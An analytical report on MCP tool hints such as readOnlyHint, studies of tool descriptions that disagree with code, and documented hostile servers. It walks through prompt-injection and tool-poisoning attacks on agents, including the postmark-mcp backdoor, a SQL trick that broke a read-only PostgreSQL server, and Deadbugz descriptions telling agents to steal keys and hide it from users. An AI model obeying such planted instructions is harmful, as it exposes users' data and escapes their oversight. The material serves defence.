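Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults* sets `readOnlyHint` to true by default for database queries in a Harvard library of scientific tools, though more specific settings can override it. This is usually right for a query, but it is riskier than MCP's own default of false. If an author adds a write operation to such a tool and forgets the override, the host receives a hint that wrongly marks the tool as read-only.

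The best evidence against widespread carelessness is that authors who use hints usually vary them. Among servers in the census with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% use more than one combination of values, which wouldn't happen if their authors pasted one block of hints onto every tool. The variation is modest, though, since on the median server that uses hints, about 79% of the tools share a combination.

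The 76.7% includes Pipeworx, and Trofimov and Novikov don't give a figure without it. If all 1,274 Pipeworx servers vary their hints as Open Notify does, the share among the other servers is at most about 68%. A framework that guesses hints from tool names would also produce different hints for different tools, even if the author never thought about them. Variation is therefore decent evidence against the crudest copying, but weaker evidence that someone considered each tool.

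The share of tools with hints is not evidence that the hints are true. Trofimov and Novikov called no tools and explicitly declined to infer what authors intended. Afsar ran no tool with side effects and recorded only whether hints were present. A hostile author who puts `readOnlyHint: true` on a deletion tool raises that share just as an honest author does, and checking the declaration requires looking at what the code does.

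### What a missing hint costs

The effect of a missing hint depends on the host. Suppose a local server has eight tools, six of which only read data, and its author left out all the hints. A host that applies the cautious defaults prompts the user for all eight. Correct hints would have prevented the six needless prompts, which can add up quickly if the agent reads often and writes rarely. Yao and colleagues estimate that prompting for every tool without a reassuring hint would more than double how often users of popular applications are asked about harmless tools.

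Those prompts give authors a reason to add hints, but the hints may be false. If users complain, an author looking for a quick fix can stop the prompts for all eight tools by marking them all read-only, including the two that write.

On a host that doesn't honour the defaults, the user can lose a prompt that mattered, and an ordinary programming slip is enough to cause this. In JavaScript, for example, a simple check treats a missing `destructiveHint` like `false`:

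```js
// A tool without hints gets no prompt
if (tool.annotations?.destructiveHint) askUser();

// A tool without hints gets a prompt
if (tool.annotations?.destructiveHint !== false) askUser();
```

The same shortcut is harmless for `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`, whose cautious default is false, but wrong for `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`, whose cautious default is true. A programmer who tests the host only on servers with complete hints would never notice the mistake.

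It is unclear how many hosts make this mistake, but the March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog acknowledges that hosts differ in how strictly they follow the defaults. Of the 41 open-source hosts and programming kits that Yao and colleagues examined, 32 ask for no approval by default, whatever the hints, so they have no prompt for the mistake to remove.

If a host lets tools without hints through, a hostile author doesn't need to lie. The author can publish a deletion tool with no hints, which leaves no false declaration for a reviewer to find. The missing hints wouldn't attract suspicion either, since 122 of the 194 servers in Afsar's sample also lack them.

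## How often tool descriptions disagree with the code

No large study appears to have checked `readOnlyHint` against the code of every tool that sets it, so the best available evidence is about the plain-language descriptions that accompany the hints. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, a June 2026 paper from Fudan University, reports that 11.2% of the audited descriptions did not match the code. Most mismatches wouldn't make a read-only hint false, but for about 2.8% of the audited tools, the main problem was a side effect that the description left out.

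### What counts as a mismatch

The Fudan researchers compare what the model can see of a tool (its name, input schema and written description) with what the code does. They call a tool inconsistent if at least one of these conditions holds:

- claimed functions ≠ actual functions
- actual effects ⊈ declared effects

The symbol ⊈ means that some of the actual effects are missing from the declared ones, so the condition on effects covers only undeclared effects. A tool that deletes files is inconsistent if its description doesn't mention deletion, but a description that lists deletions the code never performs passes. The condition on functions covers mismatches in both directions, so a description that claims more functionality than the code has also counts as a mismatch.

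The researchers distinguish seven kinds of mismatch and illustrate them with a tool for searching local files by name. The last column below considers whether `readOnlyHint: true` would also be wrong for the same code:

| Kind of mismatch | Example | Would `readOnlyHint: true` be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | The tool also searches cloud storage | No |
| Overclaimed function | The description promises a cloud search that the code lacks | No |
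| Misclaimed function | The tool deletes the file | Yes |
| Ambiguous function | The description reads only "process local files" | No, because the code only searches |
| Heavy resource use | The tool indexes the whole disk first | Yes, if it saves the index |
| Changed state | The tool changes the folder's permissions | Yes |
| Data leak | The tool uploads the search term to an outside server | Not clearly, but `openWorldHint: false` would be |

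Heavy resource use, changed state and data leaks make up the category that the researchers call undeclared side effects.

### Asking the same question both ways

The researchers' checker analyzes a tool's code without running it. It finds the function that handles a call to the tool and follows its calls to other parts of the project, up to three levels deep. It also lists operations that often have side effects, such as network requests, file deletions and operating system commands. It then gives the code and the tool's description to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model.

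Language models tend towards the answer a question suggests, so the checker prompts the model twice, once to confirm that the description and code are consistent and once to look for inconsistencies. If both answers give the same verdict and the same kind of mismatch, the checker accepts the result. Otherwise, it sends both sets of reasons back to the model for a final decision.

To test the checker, the researchers randomly chose 200 real tools it had classified as consistent and 200 it had classified as inconsistent, then labelled all 400 by hand. Precision is the share of flagged tools that really are inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the checker flags.

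| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only whether the pair is consistent | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Ask only whether it is inconsistent | 78.8% | 100.0% |
| Ask both and arbitrate | 96.0% | 97.5% |

A model prompted to expect consistency misses more than half of the problems, while one prompted to expect trouble finds them all but raises many false alarms. The combined method needed arbitration for 153 of the 400 tools, so the two prompts often led to different answers about the same code.

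The 97.5% recall is probably too high for the full dataset, because half of the test sample consisted of tools that the checker had flagged. Reviewers found five missed mismatches among the 200 tools it had passed, a rate of 2.5%. At that rate, it would have missed about 378 mismatches among the 15,123 tools it passed in the full dataset. Recall would then be about 83%, and the true share of inconsistent tools would be about 13%, up from 11.2%. This estimate rests on only five cases, so the number of missed mismatches could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 870.

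Other scanners did much worse on the same sample. Of the 197 tools that reviewers judged inconsistent, the checker flagged 192. Agent Scan, a security scanner for agents and MCP servers, flagged 50, and Semgrep, a general code scanner, flagged five. Both scanners mostly look for known attacks or unsafe code, so a clean result from either is weak evidence that a description is accurate.

### Where the mismatches are

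The researchers extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. They could audit 17,030 of them, and the checker flagged 1,907 whose descriptions were inconsistent with their code. The flagged tools came from 775 servers, or 35.0% of the total.

Another 2,170 tools had no description. The researchers suggest that some authors don't understand how the Python library works. The library can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of the function, so an author who writes no comment publishes a tool without a description.

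Functions that differ from the description account for 75.2% of the mismatches. The most common kind, at 35.4%, is a description that includes a feature the code doesn't have. Authors may have described features they planned to add, or removed a feature and forgotten to update the text. An agent that picks such a tool will usually just fail at its task, though the consequences are worse if the missing feature is a safeguard.

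Mismatches are concentrated in a small share of servers. The 183 servers (8.27%) with three or more inconsistent tools account for 60.3% of all cases. Some clustering would occur even if every author were equally careless, because servers with more tools have more opportunities for error. But mismatches on the same server also tend to be of the same kind. Across servers with several mismatches, 66% of the inconsistent tools share their server's most common kind. The researchers think shared templates and writing habits may explain this.

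If carelessness spreads through templates, one wrong declaration is a good reason to check the server's other tools. Finding several accurate declarations is much weaker evidence that the rest are accurate. A hostile author needs only one misleading tool and can describe all the others accurately, so a reviewer who samples five tools from a server of fifty may well find nothing wrong. Exactly one tool is inconsistent on 427 servers, but the count doesn't show whether any of those mismatches was deliberate.

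The researchers chose not to infer intent. They point out that a mismatch can arise when code changes and its description doesn't, and they avoid accusing individual maintainers of malice. The 11.2% rate therefore covers all authors together. It probably reflects mostly carelessness, since hostile authors appear to be rare, but it doesn't measure how often a hostile author's description is false.

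An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), found fewer affected servers but used a different measure. It compared the documentation of 10,240 servers with their code and found substantial mismatches in 1,393, or 13.6%. It counted a server only if the documentation covered less than 80% of what the code could do, so a large server with one misleading tool would not count. It also ignored features that the documentation promised but the code lacked.

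Li and colleagues give one example that is close to a false read-only hint. The documentation for a server called zerops-mcp describes it as providing read-only access to GitHub, but its code contains a function that changes user information. An agent may not be able to call that function, because Li and colleagues analysed functions throughout each project, including some that a server might not offer as tools. They also found that the most severe mismatches largely disappear among highly popular servers, so users probably encounter these mismatches less often than the share of affected servers would suggest.

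### An estimate for false read-only hints

Undeclared side effects are the category closest to a false `readOnlyHint: true`. They account for about 473 of the 1,907 mismatches (24.8%), or 2.8% of the 17,030 tools audited. This is only a rough guide to how often read-only hints are false, because the Fudan researchers judged descriptions and examined none of the four hints.

The estimate could be too high because some undeclared side effects leave a hint correct. One real tool's description says that it saves generated code to a file, but not that it also changes the file's permissions. Because the tool is meant to write a file, its author would have good reason to set `readOnlyHint: false`, and a cautious host would ask before the call. The category also includes data leaks, which can happen without the tool changing anything.

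It could also be too low. The researchers counted each mismatch once, by its main type, so a tool with both a false promise and an undeclared write may appear only under false promises. A tool that deletes files when it should search for them is also not counted in the 24.8%, even though a read-only hint on it would be badly wrong.

Dividing by all 17,030 tools can also understate how often read-only claims are false, because many of these tools openly write or delete, and their authors have little reason to claim that they only read. If 10,000 of the descriptions presented their tools as read-only and all 473 cases were among them, 4.7% of those claims would be false.

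Yao and colleagues come closer to testing the hints because they read source code to decide which tools are destructive. In 5.4% of their weighted pairings of destructive tools with hosts, the tool is marked read-only or non-destructive and the server asks for no confirmation. The share rises to at least 10.6% when they include tools their program had not flagged. But these are shares of pairings with destructive tools, so they don't show what fraction of read-only hints are false either.

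Some tools carry false hints. In *The MCP Security Crisis*, Akav Labs describes a tool for the Redis database that was marked read-only in its metadata but accepted a command that erases the entire database.

### An order tool and a "safe" SQL tool

One real example in the Fudan study is a tool that submits orders to the MAX exchange. According to its description, "a confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution", but its code sends the order immediately.

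Suppose a user asks an agent to prepare an order for review. According to the tool's description, the user will get a chance to approve the order, so the model calls the tool without confirming in the chat. If the host doesn't prompt the user either, the exchange receives the order before the user has approved it. The description would have been safer without the claim about approval, because the model might then have confirmed with the user first.

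The author may have been honest and assumed that the host would show the prompt. Other authors rely on hosts in this way. Yao and colleagues cite a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default because its author expects hosts to ask, but most of the hosts they examined don't ask. A hostile author could write the same sentence to make the tool look safe, and the Fudan researchers cite the order tool as an example of a mismatch that an attacker could exploit.

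The order tool also shows that a description can be false while the hints are true. If its author correctly set `readOnlyHint: false`, a host that followed the cautious defaults would ask for confirmation before placing the order, unless another hint indicated low risk. With that confirmation step, the false description would do little harm.

Another example is a tool described as a way to "execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database". SQL is the standard language for working with databases, and its statements can read, change or delete records. The tool's code runs any SQL statement without checking that it only reads data, then commits the result, which makes any change permanent.

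When a user asks how many employees earn more than a certain amount, the tool works as its author presumably intended. The model writes a statement that only reads the records, so the commit has nothing to save. An author who tests the tool with questions like this will see no problem. But if the model misunderstands a request, or follows instructions planted in a document, it can write a statement that sets every salary to zero, and the tool will run it and save the result.

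A careless author could easily mark this tool read-only, since its function is called `query_data` and most people use queries to look things up. But a hint applies to every call a tool accepts, so the author has to set it for the most dangerous statement the tool will run. The correct values are `readOnlyHint: false` and `destructiveHint: true`. With those values, a host that relies on hints will also prompt the user before harmless lookups. An author who wants to avoid those prompts can offer separate tools for reading and writing, but the reading tool must then block writes effectively.

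### Hints compared with reversibility labels

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compared hints with another set of judgments about the same tools. They assign each tool a class according to whether someone could undo its effects, and they convert its hints into the same classes:

| Class | Meaning | Hints that convert to it |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Read-only |
| R1 | The user can restore the earlier state | Not read-only, non-destructive, closed-world |
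| R2 | A further action can make up for it at a known cost | None |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Not read-only, destructive, closed-world |
| R4 | Irreversible | Not read-only, open-world |

The conversion from hints to classes fills in missing hints with the cautious defaults. Waghmare and Sufi had comparable hints for 481 tools on 14 servers. The class from the hints matched their draft label for 363 tools and differed for 118 (24.5%). Of those 118, the hints gave the more cautious class for 85 and the less cautious class for 33.

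Many of these differences would not affect a user. For example, a host that requires approval at R2 and above would prompt for both R3 and R4 tools. The approval decision changed for 61 tools. For 41 of them, the hints would trigger a prompt that the label didn't require. The other 20 are more worrying, because the label required approval and the hints didn't. Ten of those 20 had a read-only hint, although Waghmare and Sufi had labelled them irreversible.

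Of the 292 tools with a read-only hint, 280 were also labeled as having no effect. Agreement was therefore 96% for the hint that matters most for skipping prompts, much higher than one would expect from the overall difference of 24.5%.

The labels behind both figures may be wrong, so neither figure is an error rate. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were stricter. The review wasn't independent, since Sufi co-wrote the paper and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. The sample also included every tool labelled R1 or R2, so the low match rate doesn't apply to the labels as a whole. But it does show that the labels are too uncertain to measure errors against.

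A hint and a label can also differ when both are correct, because they describe different things. For example, a tool might send a document to an outside service and return a summary without changing the user's files. A read-only hint would be defensible, but so would an R4 label, because the user can't take the document back from the service. The conversion also creates differences, because no combination of hints produces R2. All 13 comparable tools labelled R2 were therefore bound to differ.

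The 20 tools are best treated as a list to check by hand. They come from reference servers and servers published by established vendors, so the comparison mostly covers authors with a reputation to protect and provides almost no evidence about hostile ones.

Waghmare and Sufi's classes describe what happens when a call succeeds as requested, excluding malfunctions. Waghmare and Sufi do warn that a database statement that starts with SELECT, the SQL keyword for reading, can still change data by calling a function. Someone who knows about such gaps can look for a request that makes an apparently read-only tool change data.

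### A read-only promise that an outsider could break

In November 2024, Anthropic released a reference server for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. The server let an agent list tables and run queries, and was described as read-only. Unlike the author of the salaries tool, the server's author had written code to enforce that limit. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains why the code didn't work.

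The server ran each query inside a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of related database operations, and PostgreSQL refuses any write inside a read-only one, so it would reject an agent's ordinary request to delete a table. When the query finished, the server closed the transaction and returned the result.

But the library that connected the server to PostgreSQL accepted several statements in one string, and one of them could end the transaction early. The remaining statements then ran without the transaction's protection, with whatever permissions the server's database account had, so the agent could delete tables if the account could.

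An attacker didn't need access to the server or its code. Datadog Security Labs describes a chatbot that uses the server to look things up in a database. An outsider sends the chatbot a message with a crafted query and a plausible reason to run it. If the chatbot passes the query on unchanged, the query can delete every table in the database.

Neither Anthropic nor the company running the chatbot meant any harm. The author made an ordinary mistake about how far the protection reached, and as a result a hostile third party could delete data. Careless errors resemble random faults until someone looks for them. An outsider who finds one can use it against a particular target, much as a hostile author would. A server's record in normal use therefore gives little reassurance, because it could handle a million ordinary queries correctly and still fail on the first one written by an attacker.

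The Datadog write-up covers the server's read-only restriction but not `readOnlyHint`, which MCP introduced four months after the server's first release. If the author had later added `readOnlyHint: true`, they would have done so in good faith, and a reviewer could have pointed to the code that supported it. But a host that skipped prompts for read-only tools would then have sent the attacker's query without asking the user.

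MCP's rule about trusted servers wouldn't have helped, because few servers could have seemed more trustworthy than one from the company that created the protocol. Under the rule, a host considers who wrote the hint, which gives no protection when the danger comes from whoever wrote the query, as it did here.

A confirmation prompt would have helped only if someone other than the attacker saw it. In the chatbot example, the attacker is the person typing and would approve the query. But if an employee asks an agent to summarise customer complaints and one complaint contains the crafted query, the prompt would go to the employee, who might wonder why a summary requires a database command.

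A check like the Fudan study's could easily miss this flaw. The description promised read-only access and the code opened a read-only transaction, so the two appear to match. The study also excluded general security vulnerabilities and examined only Python servers, and this one was not written in Python. The 2.8% estimate therefore leaves out read-only promises that hold in normal use but fail under attack.

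### Repairing the promise

The fix took months to reach users. A security researcher reported the flaw on 27 November 2024, eight days after the first release. Datadog found it independently and reported it, with a patch, on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the server, released a fix on the day Datadog sent it one. Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May, six months after the first report, and archived the server the same day.

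The packages people installed remained unpatched, and an author's correction doesn't protect anyone who keeps installing the old version. In August 2025, Datadog Security Labs counted about 21,000 weekly downloads of the vulnerable version from npm and another 1,000 from Docker Hub, which distributes ready-to-run software. Automated systems account for some downloads, so these aren't counts of users.

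Datadog's patch makes the server send each query in a form that allows only one statement, so a query can no longer end the transaction and then run another command. The patch also closes the database connection after every call. The original server reused connections, so one user's query could change settings that affected the next user's query. For example, an attacker could set a time limit so short that other people's queries failed.

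Similar flaws appeared in another company's server a year later. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud business, concerns a PostgreSQL server that tried to enforce read-only access by rejecting a list of forbidden inputs. The list was incomplete, so an outsider could change data in the database by placing crafted SQL in content that a legitimate user's agent would process. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a more serious flaw in the same server's default read-only mode. If the database account had powerful enough permissions, an outsider could run operating system commands on the computer that hosted the database.

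AWS fixed both flaws in version 1.1.7 but describes a restricted database account as the strongest protection. If the account can only read, PostgreSQL blocks changes to the data even when a crafted query gets past the server's checks. Datadog Security Labs also recommends restricted accounts, though it notes that one would not have prevented the attack on shared connection settings in the old Anthropic server. The person who installs the server can set these permissions without relying on its author's hints or skill at filtering SQL.

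## The postmark-mcp backdoor and other hostile servers

The best-documented hostile MCP server, postmark-mcp, stole users' email in September 2025 without sending any hints. No documented attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to have relied on a false hint. False hints can still help a hostile author under certain conditions, which will become more common if more hosts rely on hints to skip prompts.

### The postmark-mcp backdoor

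Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, offers an MCP server on GitHub that lets an agent send messages through Postmark, but had not published it on npm. Someone else copied the code and published it there as postmark-mcp. The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, reports that the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of each email, hidden from the other recipients, to an outside address that Koi linked to the publisher.

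Koi's account suggests that developers had relied on the package for a long time before it became malicious. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) gives a much shorter timeline. The package first appeared on 15 September, and the last malicious version came out on 17 September, so the harmless phase lasted about two days.

Koi guesses that the attack exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumes that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads represent organisations actively using it, and that each of those 300 organisations sends 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download count is a measurement. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, which is compatible with Koi's weekly figure because the package was on npm for only about ten days. But some of those downloads were of harmless versions, and one organisation can download a package many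 times, so the number of victims is unknown.

Koi also writes that the package copied every email, but in the code of the last version, 1.0.18, which Snyk published, only one of the two tools that send email adds the blind copy. Messages that an agent sent with the other tool, which uses a saved template, went only to their intended recipients.

The publisher didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package, which was gone from npm by 25 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software security problems, followed on 26 September. Wherever the package was already installed, it kept sending blind copies of emails. Postmark said that it had no involvement and that its own service was unaffected. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

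### What hints could have done

None of the four tools in version 1.0.18 had any hints. A host that followed the cautious defaults would therefore have asked the user before every call. That is the most protection hints can give, and the emails would still have leaked. Suppose a user asks the agent to send an invoice to a customer. The approval prompt shows the customer's address, the subject and the text, because the model supplied them. It doesn't show the publisher's address, because the server adds that after the call arrives. The user approves, Postmark delivers the invoice to both addresses, and the server returns a success message that names only the customer.

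Accurate hints would have been the same for the harmless and malicious versions. Sending an email is not read-only, repeating the call sends a second email, and the tool emails outside recipients, so the correct values include `readOnlyHint: false`, `idempotentHint: false` and `openWorldHint: true`. The proposed `egressHint` wouldn't distinguish the versions either, since any email tool sends data out.

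A false hint would have gained the publisher little. Setting `readOnlyHint: true` on `sendEmail` would have led some hosts to send messages without asking, but users wanted to send those messages anyway. A reviewer could also have noticed the false hint, because a tool named `sendEmail` obviously does more than read.

The network controls that MCP's maintainers recommend could easily have failed to stop the copied emails. The server passed the extra address to Postmark with the message, so Postmark's systems sent the copy. A sandbox that let the server contact only Postmark would have allowed this. Snyk's advice to block the extra address's domain has the same weakness if a company applies the block only to its own network.

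Staying on a version before 1.0.16 would have avoided the backdoor. Kraishan recommends that hosts record a fingerprint of each installed package and alert the user to any change. A user of version 1.0.15 would then have received a warning before 1.0.16 ran, though not an explanation of what the new line did. Hosts couldn't have detected the update from the version number the server sent them, because it was still 1.0.0 in package version 1.0.18.

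### When a false hint helps a hostile author

A false hint removes a useful approval prompt only if the host acts on the hint, the host would otherwise have asked the user, and the user would have refused. Users of postmark-mcp would have approved the emails, so a prompt would not have stopped that attack. Most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined ask for no approval by default, so there is often no prompt for a false hint to remove. Users can also remove the prompt themselves. Beretta, Carlock and Pease note in *MCP Tools* that users sometimes accept a series of tool calls automatically without checking the inputs or outputs.

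A user is most likely to refuse when the model puts something unexpected into the call. Suppose a remote travel server offers a tool called `check_fare` that actually buys a ticket. A confirmation prompt would show that the model is about to send the user's card number, which a fare check shouldn't need, so the user may well refuse. If the tool has `readOnlyHint: true` and the host relies on it, the card number goes out without a prompt and the server buys the ticket. All three conditions hold, and the false hint took away the user's chance to refuse.

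Its effect also grows with repetition, because each prompt is another chance to notice something. If a user would refuse one such call in 20, and each decision is independent, the chance of approving 20 in a row is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So about 64% of such users would refuse at least once, but with the false hint none of them gets the chance. The true difference is probably smaller, because real decisions aren't independent and people who have approved a tool several times tend to stop reading.

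False hints could matter even though hostile authors have other methods, because a false hint takes one line to write, is easy to copy to other servers, and works on every call in every host that applies the same rule. An attacker who relies on users approving prompts has to get each user's approval separately.

### Attacks that need no false hint

A local server can do harm before the host has seen any hints, because the host has to start the server's code before it can request them. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) mentions a second hostile package that Koi found. It started as a working command tool, but a later update added two backdoors, one that ran on installation and one that ran while the server was in use. The installation backdoor needed no tool call, so no hint could have affected it.

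Hostile authors can also put instructions to the model in a tool's description, and these can influence the model before the agent calls any tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) argues that approving individual calls therefore offers only an illusion of oversight.

Even when one server is hostile, the hints on other servers seem to matter if the attack needs a call to one of them. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such an attack, which Fogel summarises. A hostile server first offered an innocent tool, then changed the tool's description to make the agent send the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker through a separate, trusted WhatsApp server. If the WhatsApp server's author had honestly marked the sending tool as not read-only, a host that relied on hints would have asked the user first, and the user might have noticed an unfamiliar recipient. If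 the author had carelessly marked the tool read-only, the host would have sent the messages without asking, and the mistake would have helped the attacker.

Attackers have since tried hidden instructions outside the laboratory. In August 2026, Fogel reported a campaign called Deadbugz, in which one GitHub account proposed changes to 23 unrelated software projects within 74 minutes. Most of the changes would have added a hostile server to a project's MCP configuration. When Fogel reviewed the projects, none had merged the change and 19 had closed it.

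The Deadbugz server offered two tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. Both worked normally for the first three calls. After that, the server returned new descriptions telling the agent to look for passwords and access keys on the user's computer and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who made one or two test calls would have seen nothing wrong.

Truthful hints could have made this attack easier. Formatting text changes nothing, so the author could have marked that tool read-only without lying, and a host that relied on the hint would have let the first three calls through without asking. The agent's tool for opening files is likely to be read-only too, so the host would also have let the agent open the user's access keys without asking. It could have asked only when the agent tried to send the keys somewhere.

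Fogel recommends that hosts fingerprint a tool's definition when the user approves it and ask again if it changes. This would catch the new descriptions in Deadbugz and a hint that changed after installation. It would have missed the change to postmark-mcp, where only the code behind the definitions changed.

Honest authors would set off many of these alerts. Of the 8,900 servers with several versions in MCP's registry, Kraishan found that 36.4% had changed their description in the registry and 370 had moved to a different web host while keeping their name. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a host can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published. These figures don't cover changes to tool definitions, which the registry doesn't record.

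### Why the lack of false hints is weak evidence

The published code shows that postmark-mcp used no hints. Fogel's account of Deadbugz mentions no false hint, and neither does its short summary of the second package Koi found. An investigator who finds stolen passwords might not record a tool's hints, so a few cases may have gone unnoticed.

A better explanation is that hostile authors have had little reason to lie in the `readOnlyHint` field. If most hosts don't ask the user anyway, a false hint gains the attacker nothing. That would change if popular hosts began to ask about every tool not marked read-only, so the record of 2025 and 2026 is a poor guide to what hostile authors would do then.

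Checking hints only at installation wouldn't be enough to stop hostile servers, because a server could change its hints after a few calls, as the Deadbugz server changed its descriptions.

### Whether a false hint sways the model

A false hint might also work without affecting any prompt. If the host shows hints to the model, the model may prefer a tool that appears safe. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, using simulated web pages that offered tools to an agent. They assumed that the page's owner was honest but that the page loaded a hostile script from another company, such as an advertising network, and that the script added its own tool. Trusting the owner would therefore not have protected the user.

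The agents had ordinary tasks such as preparing a sales report, and the hostile tool was never necessary. Whenever an agent called it, the tool sent task data to the researchers' stand-in for an attacker. The table shows how often this happened in the three tests that bear most directly on the read-only hint:

| Tool name | Read-only hint | Description | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
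|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | No | Neutral | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Like a routine business step | Yes | Neutral | 60% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Like a routine business step | Yes | Presents the tool as read-only | 10% | 8% | 0% | 6% |

The comparison behind the 87% doesn't support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the read-only hint can influence a model on its own, because the tool's name changed as well as its hint. They report separately that a businesslike name with a neutral description can be enough to make agents call a hostile tool. They would have needed to test the same name without the hint to isolate the hint's effect.

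The third row makes a strong effect look less likely, because agents rarely called that tool even though it had a read-only hint and a matching description. The task may explain part of the gap, since the 87% comes from a single task and the 6% is an average over four tasks in a different test. The number of runs may explain more, since every result in the single-task test is a multiple of 20%, which suggests as few as five runs per model. In the same test, adding a second misleading field to a misleading description cut Claude's rate from 100% to 0%, which is hard to explain unless the results are very sensitive to small changes.

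The evidence on descriptions is more consistent. In the four-task test, a description that presented the hostile tool as a required step succeeded in 59% of runs on average, and the agent still completed the user's task in 81% of runs. A user who read only the finished report would often have noticed nothing wrong. A hostile author can therefore influence the model more reliably with a description than with a false hint.

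Lee and colleagues also tested restricting the data that tools from outside scripts could receive, a defence that didn't depend on the model's judgement. Agents still called the hostile tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. They ran all these tests in a simplified setup without Chrome's own version of WebMCP, so the rates could differ in a real browser.

### How common hostile servers are

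Nobody has reliably estimated what share of servers are hostile. The best evidence concerns overt instructions in tool descriptions, and suggests these are very rare.

Kraishan's upper bound of 0.027% is probably too low. The scanner could check for hidden instructions only in tool definitions it had extracted from the code, and it extracted them from 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Zero cases in 4,238 repositories gives an upper bound of about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. Because the scanner found no cases, Kraishan also couldn't measure how well it detects real hidden instructions.

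In smaller scans, false alarms can easily inflate the figure. Northecho, a personal project, scanned 1,139 servers and flagged seven for hidden instructions, but its author checked them by hand and found that all seven were false alarms. Two were security tools that contained a suspicious phrase because they search for it. *AgentBound* (2025) cites an earlier study in which a scanner flagged 5% of 73 servers, or about four. Taken at face value, that rate is more than 50 times the upper bound of 0.09%.

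*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) examined existing scanners for MCP servers. The researchers collected 64,611 servers and got more than 37,288 of them running so they could be studied in operation. The scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Results were also inconsistent across scanners.

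Even a correct alert is usually weak evidence of the author's intentions, since a risky server may only have a careless flaw. These flaws are much more common than known attacks. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that 600 to 1,650 of more than 19,000 MCP repositories (3.1% to 8.6%) contain an exploitable flaw. The Fudan study found that accidental mismatches between descriptions and code are also common.

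Scanners also miss hostile servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a test with 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. The widely used scanner mcp-scan detected only four, all with malicious instructions in their tool descriptions. Snyk recommends the same scanner in its article on postmark-mcp, while acknowledging that the attack was in the code and not in text meant for the model. Kraishan's search for hidden instructions would have missed postmark-mcp for the same reason, so even the corrected bound of 0.09% doesn't cover attacks like it.

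Detecting those attacks requires comparing what a tool does with what it is supposed to do. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a detector called Connor that works out each tool's purpose, then checks its behaviour step by step for departures from it. Connor scored 94.6% on their test set, on a measure that combines precision and recall. It also identified two malicious servers when they ran it on real ones.

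## Two earlier web declarations that software trusted

Web software has previously acted automatically on sites' declarations about themselves, without anyone checking whether they were true. In 2005, Google Web Accelerator deleted users' data because it relied on a rule that ordinary links only retrieve pages, which some sites had broken, largely through carelessness. For more than a decade, Internet Explorer decided which cookies to accept by reading sites' privacy statements. Thousands of sites had copied these statements or made them up, mostly because developers who meant no harm wanted the browser to stop blocking their cookies.

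### The rule that GET requests are safe

Browsers request pages over HTTP, and each request names a method. GET retrieves something, POST submits data and DELETE removes something. The current standard, RFC 9110, defines GET as a "safe" method. Infusionsoft's *HTTP Methods*, a guide for programmers, explains that safe methods are essentially read-only, and that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server.

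The rule works much like `readOnlyHint`. Browsers fetch ordinary links with GET, so an author who puts an address behind a link has in effect declared that fetching it changes nothing. HTTP doesn't check this, so a server can delete a file in response to a GET request. The standard also has a counterpart to `idempotentHint`, since it defines DELETE as unsafe but idempotent.

The rule lets software fetch pages without asking anyone. Search engines rely on it to follow links. *GET*, a section of RFC 9110 (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), describes the method as the focus of almost all performance optimisations. One such optimisation is to fetch a page before the user asks for it.

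### Google Web Accelerator

Google released Web Accelerator in early May 2005. Users installed it on their own computers, and it sped up browsing by fetching linked pages in advance. Its requests carried the user's login, so it could also reach pages that only that user could see.

Within days, customers of the software company 37signals reported that their pages in Backpack, its online organiser, were disappearing. In *Google Web Accelerator*, Jason Fried (2005) explained that Backpack used ordinary links for actions such as "delete this", and the accelerator was following them. Backpack did ask users to confirm deletions, but it used a script that ran when someone clicked the link. The accelerator requested the address without clicking, so the script never ran. In the comments, one reader reported losing sales leads from a company database, and another couldn't stay logged in to webmail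 because the accelerator kept following the sign-out link.

People disagreed about who was to blame. Lefkowitz, in *Google Web Accelerator == Pitiless Enforcer of Web Design Patterns*, argued that common usage is wrong where it conflicts with the standard. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, replied to such arguments that the standard then in force said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" take an action, which allows exceptions. An earlier version, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, had said "should never".

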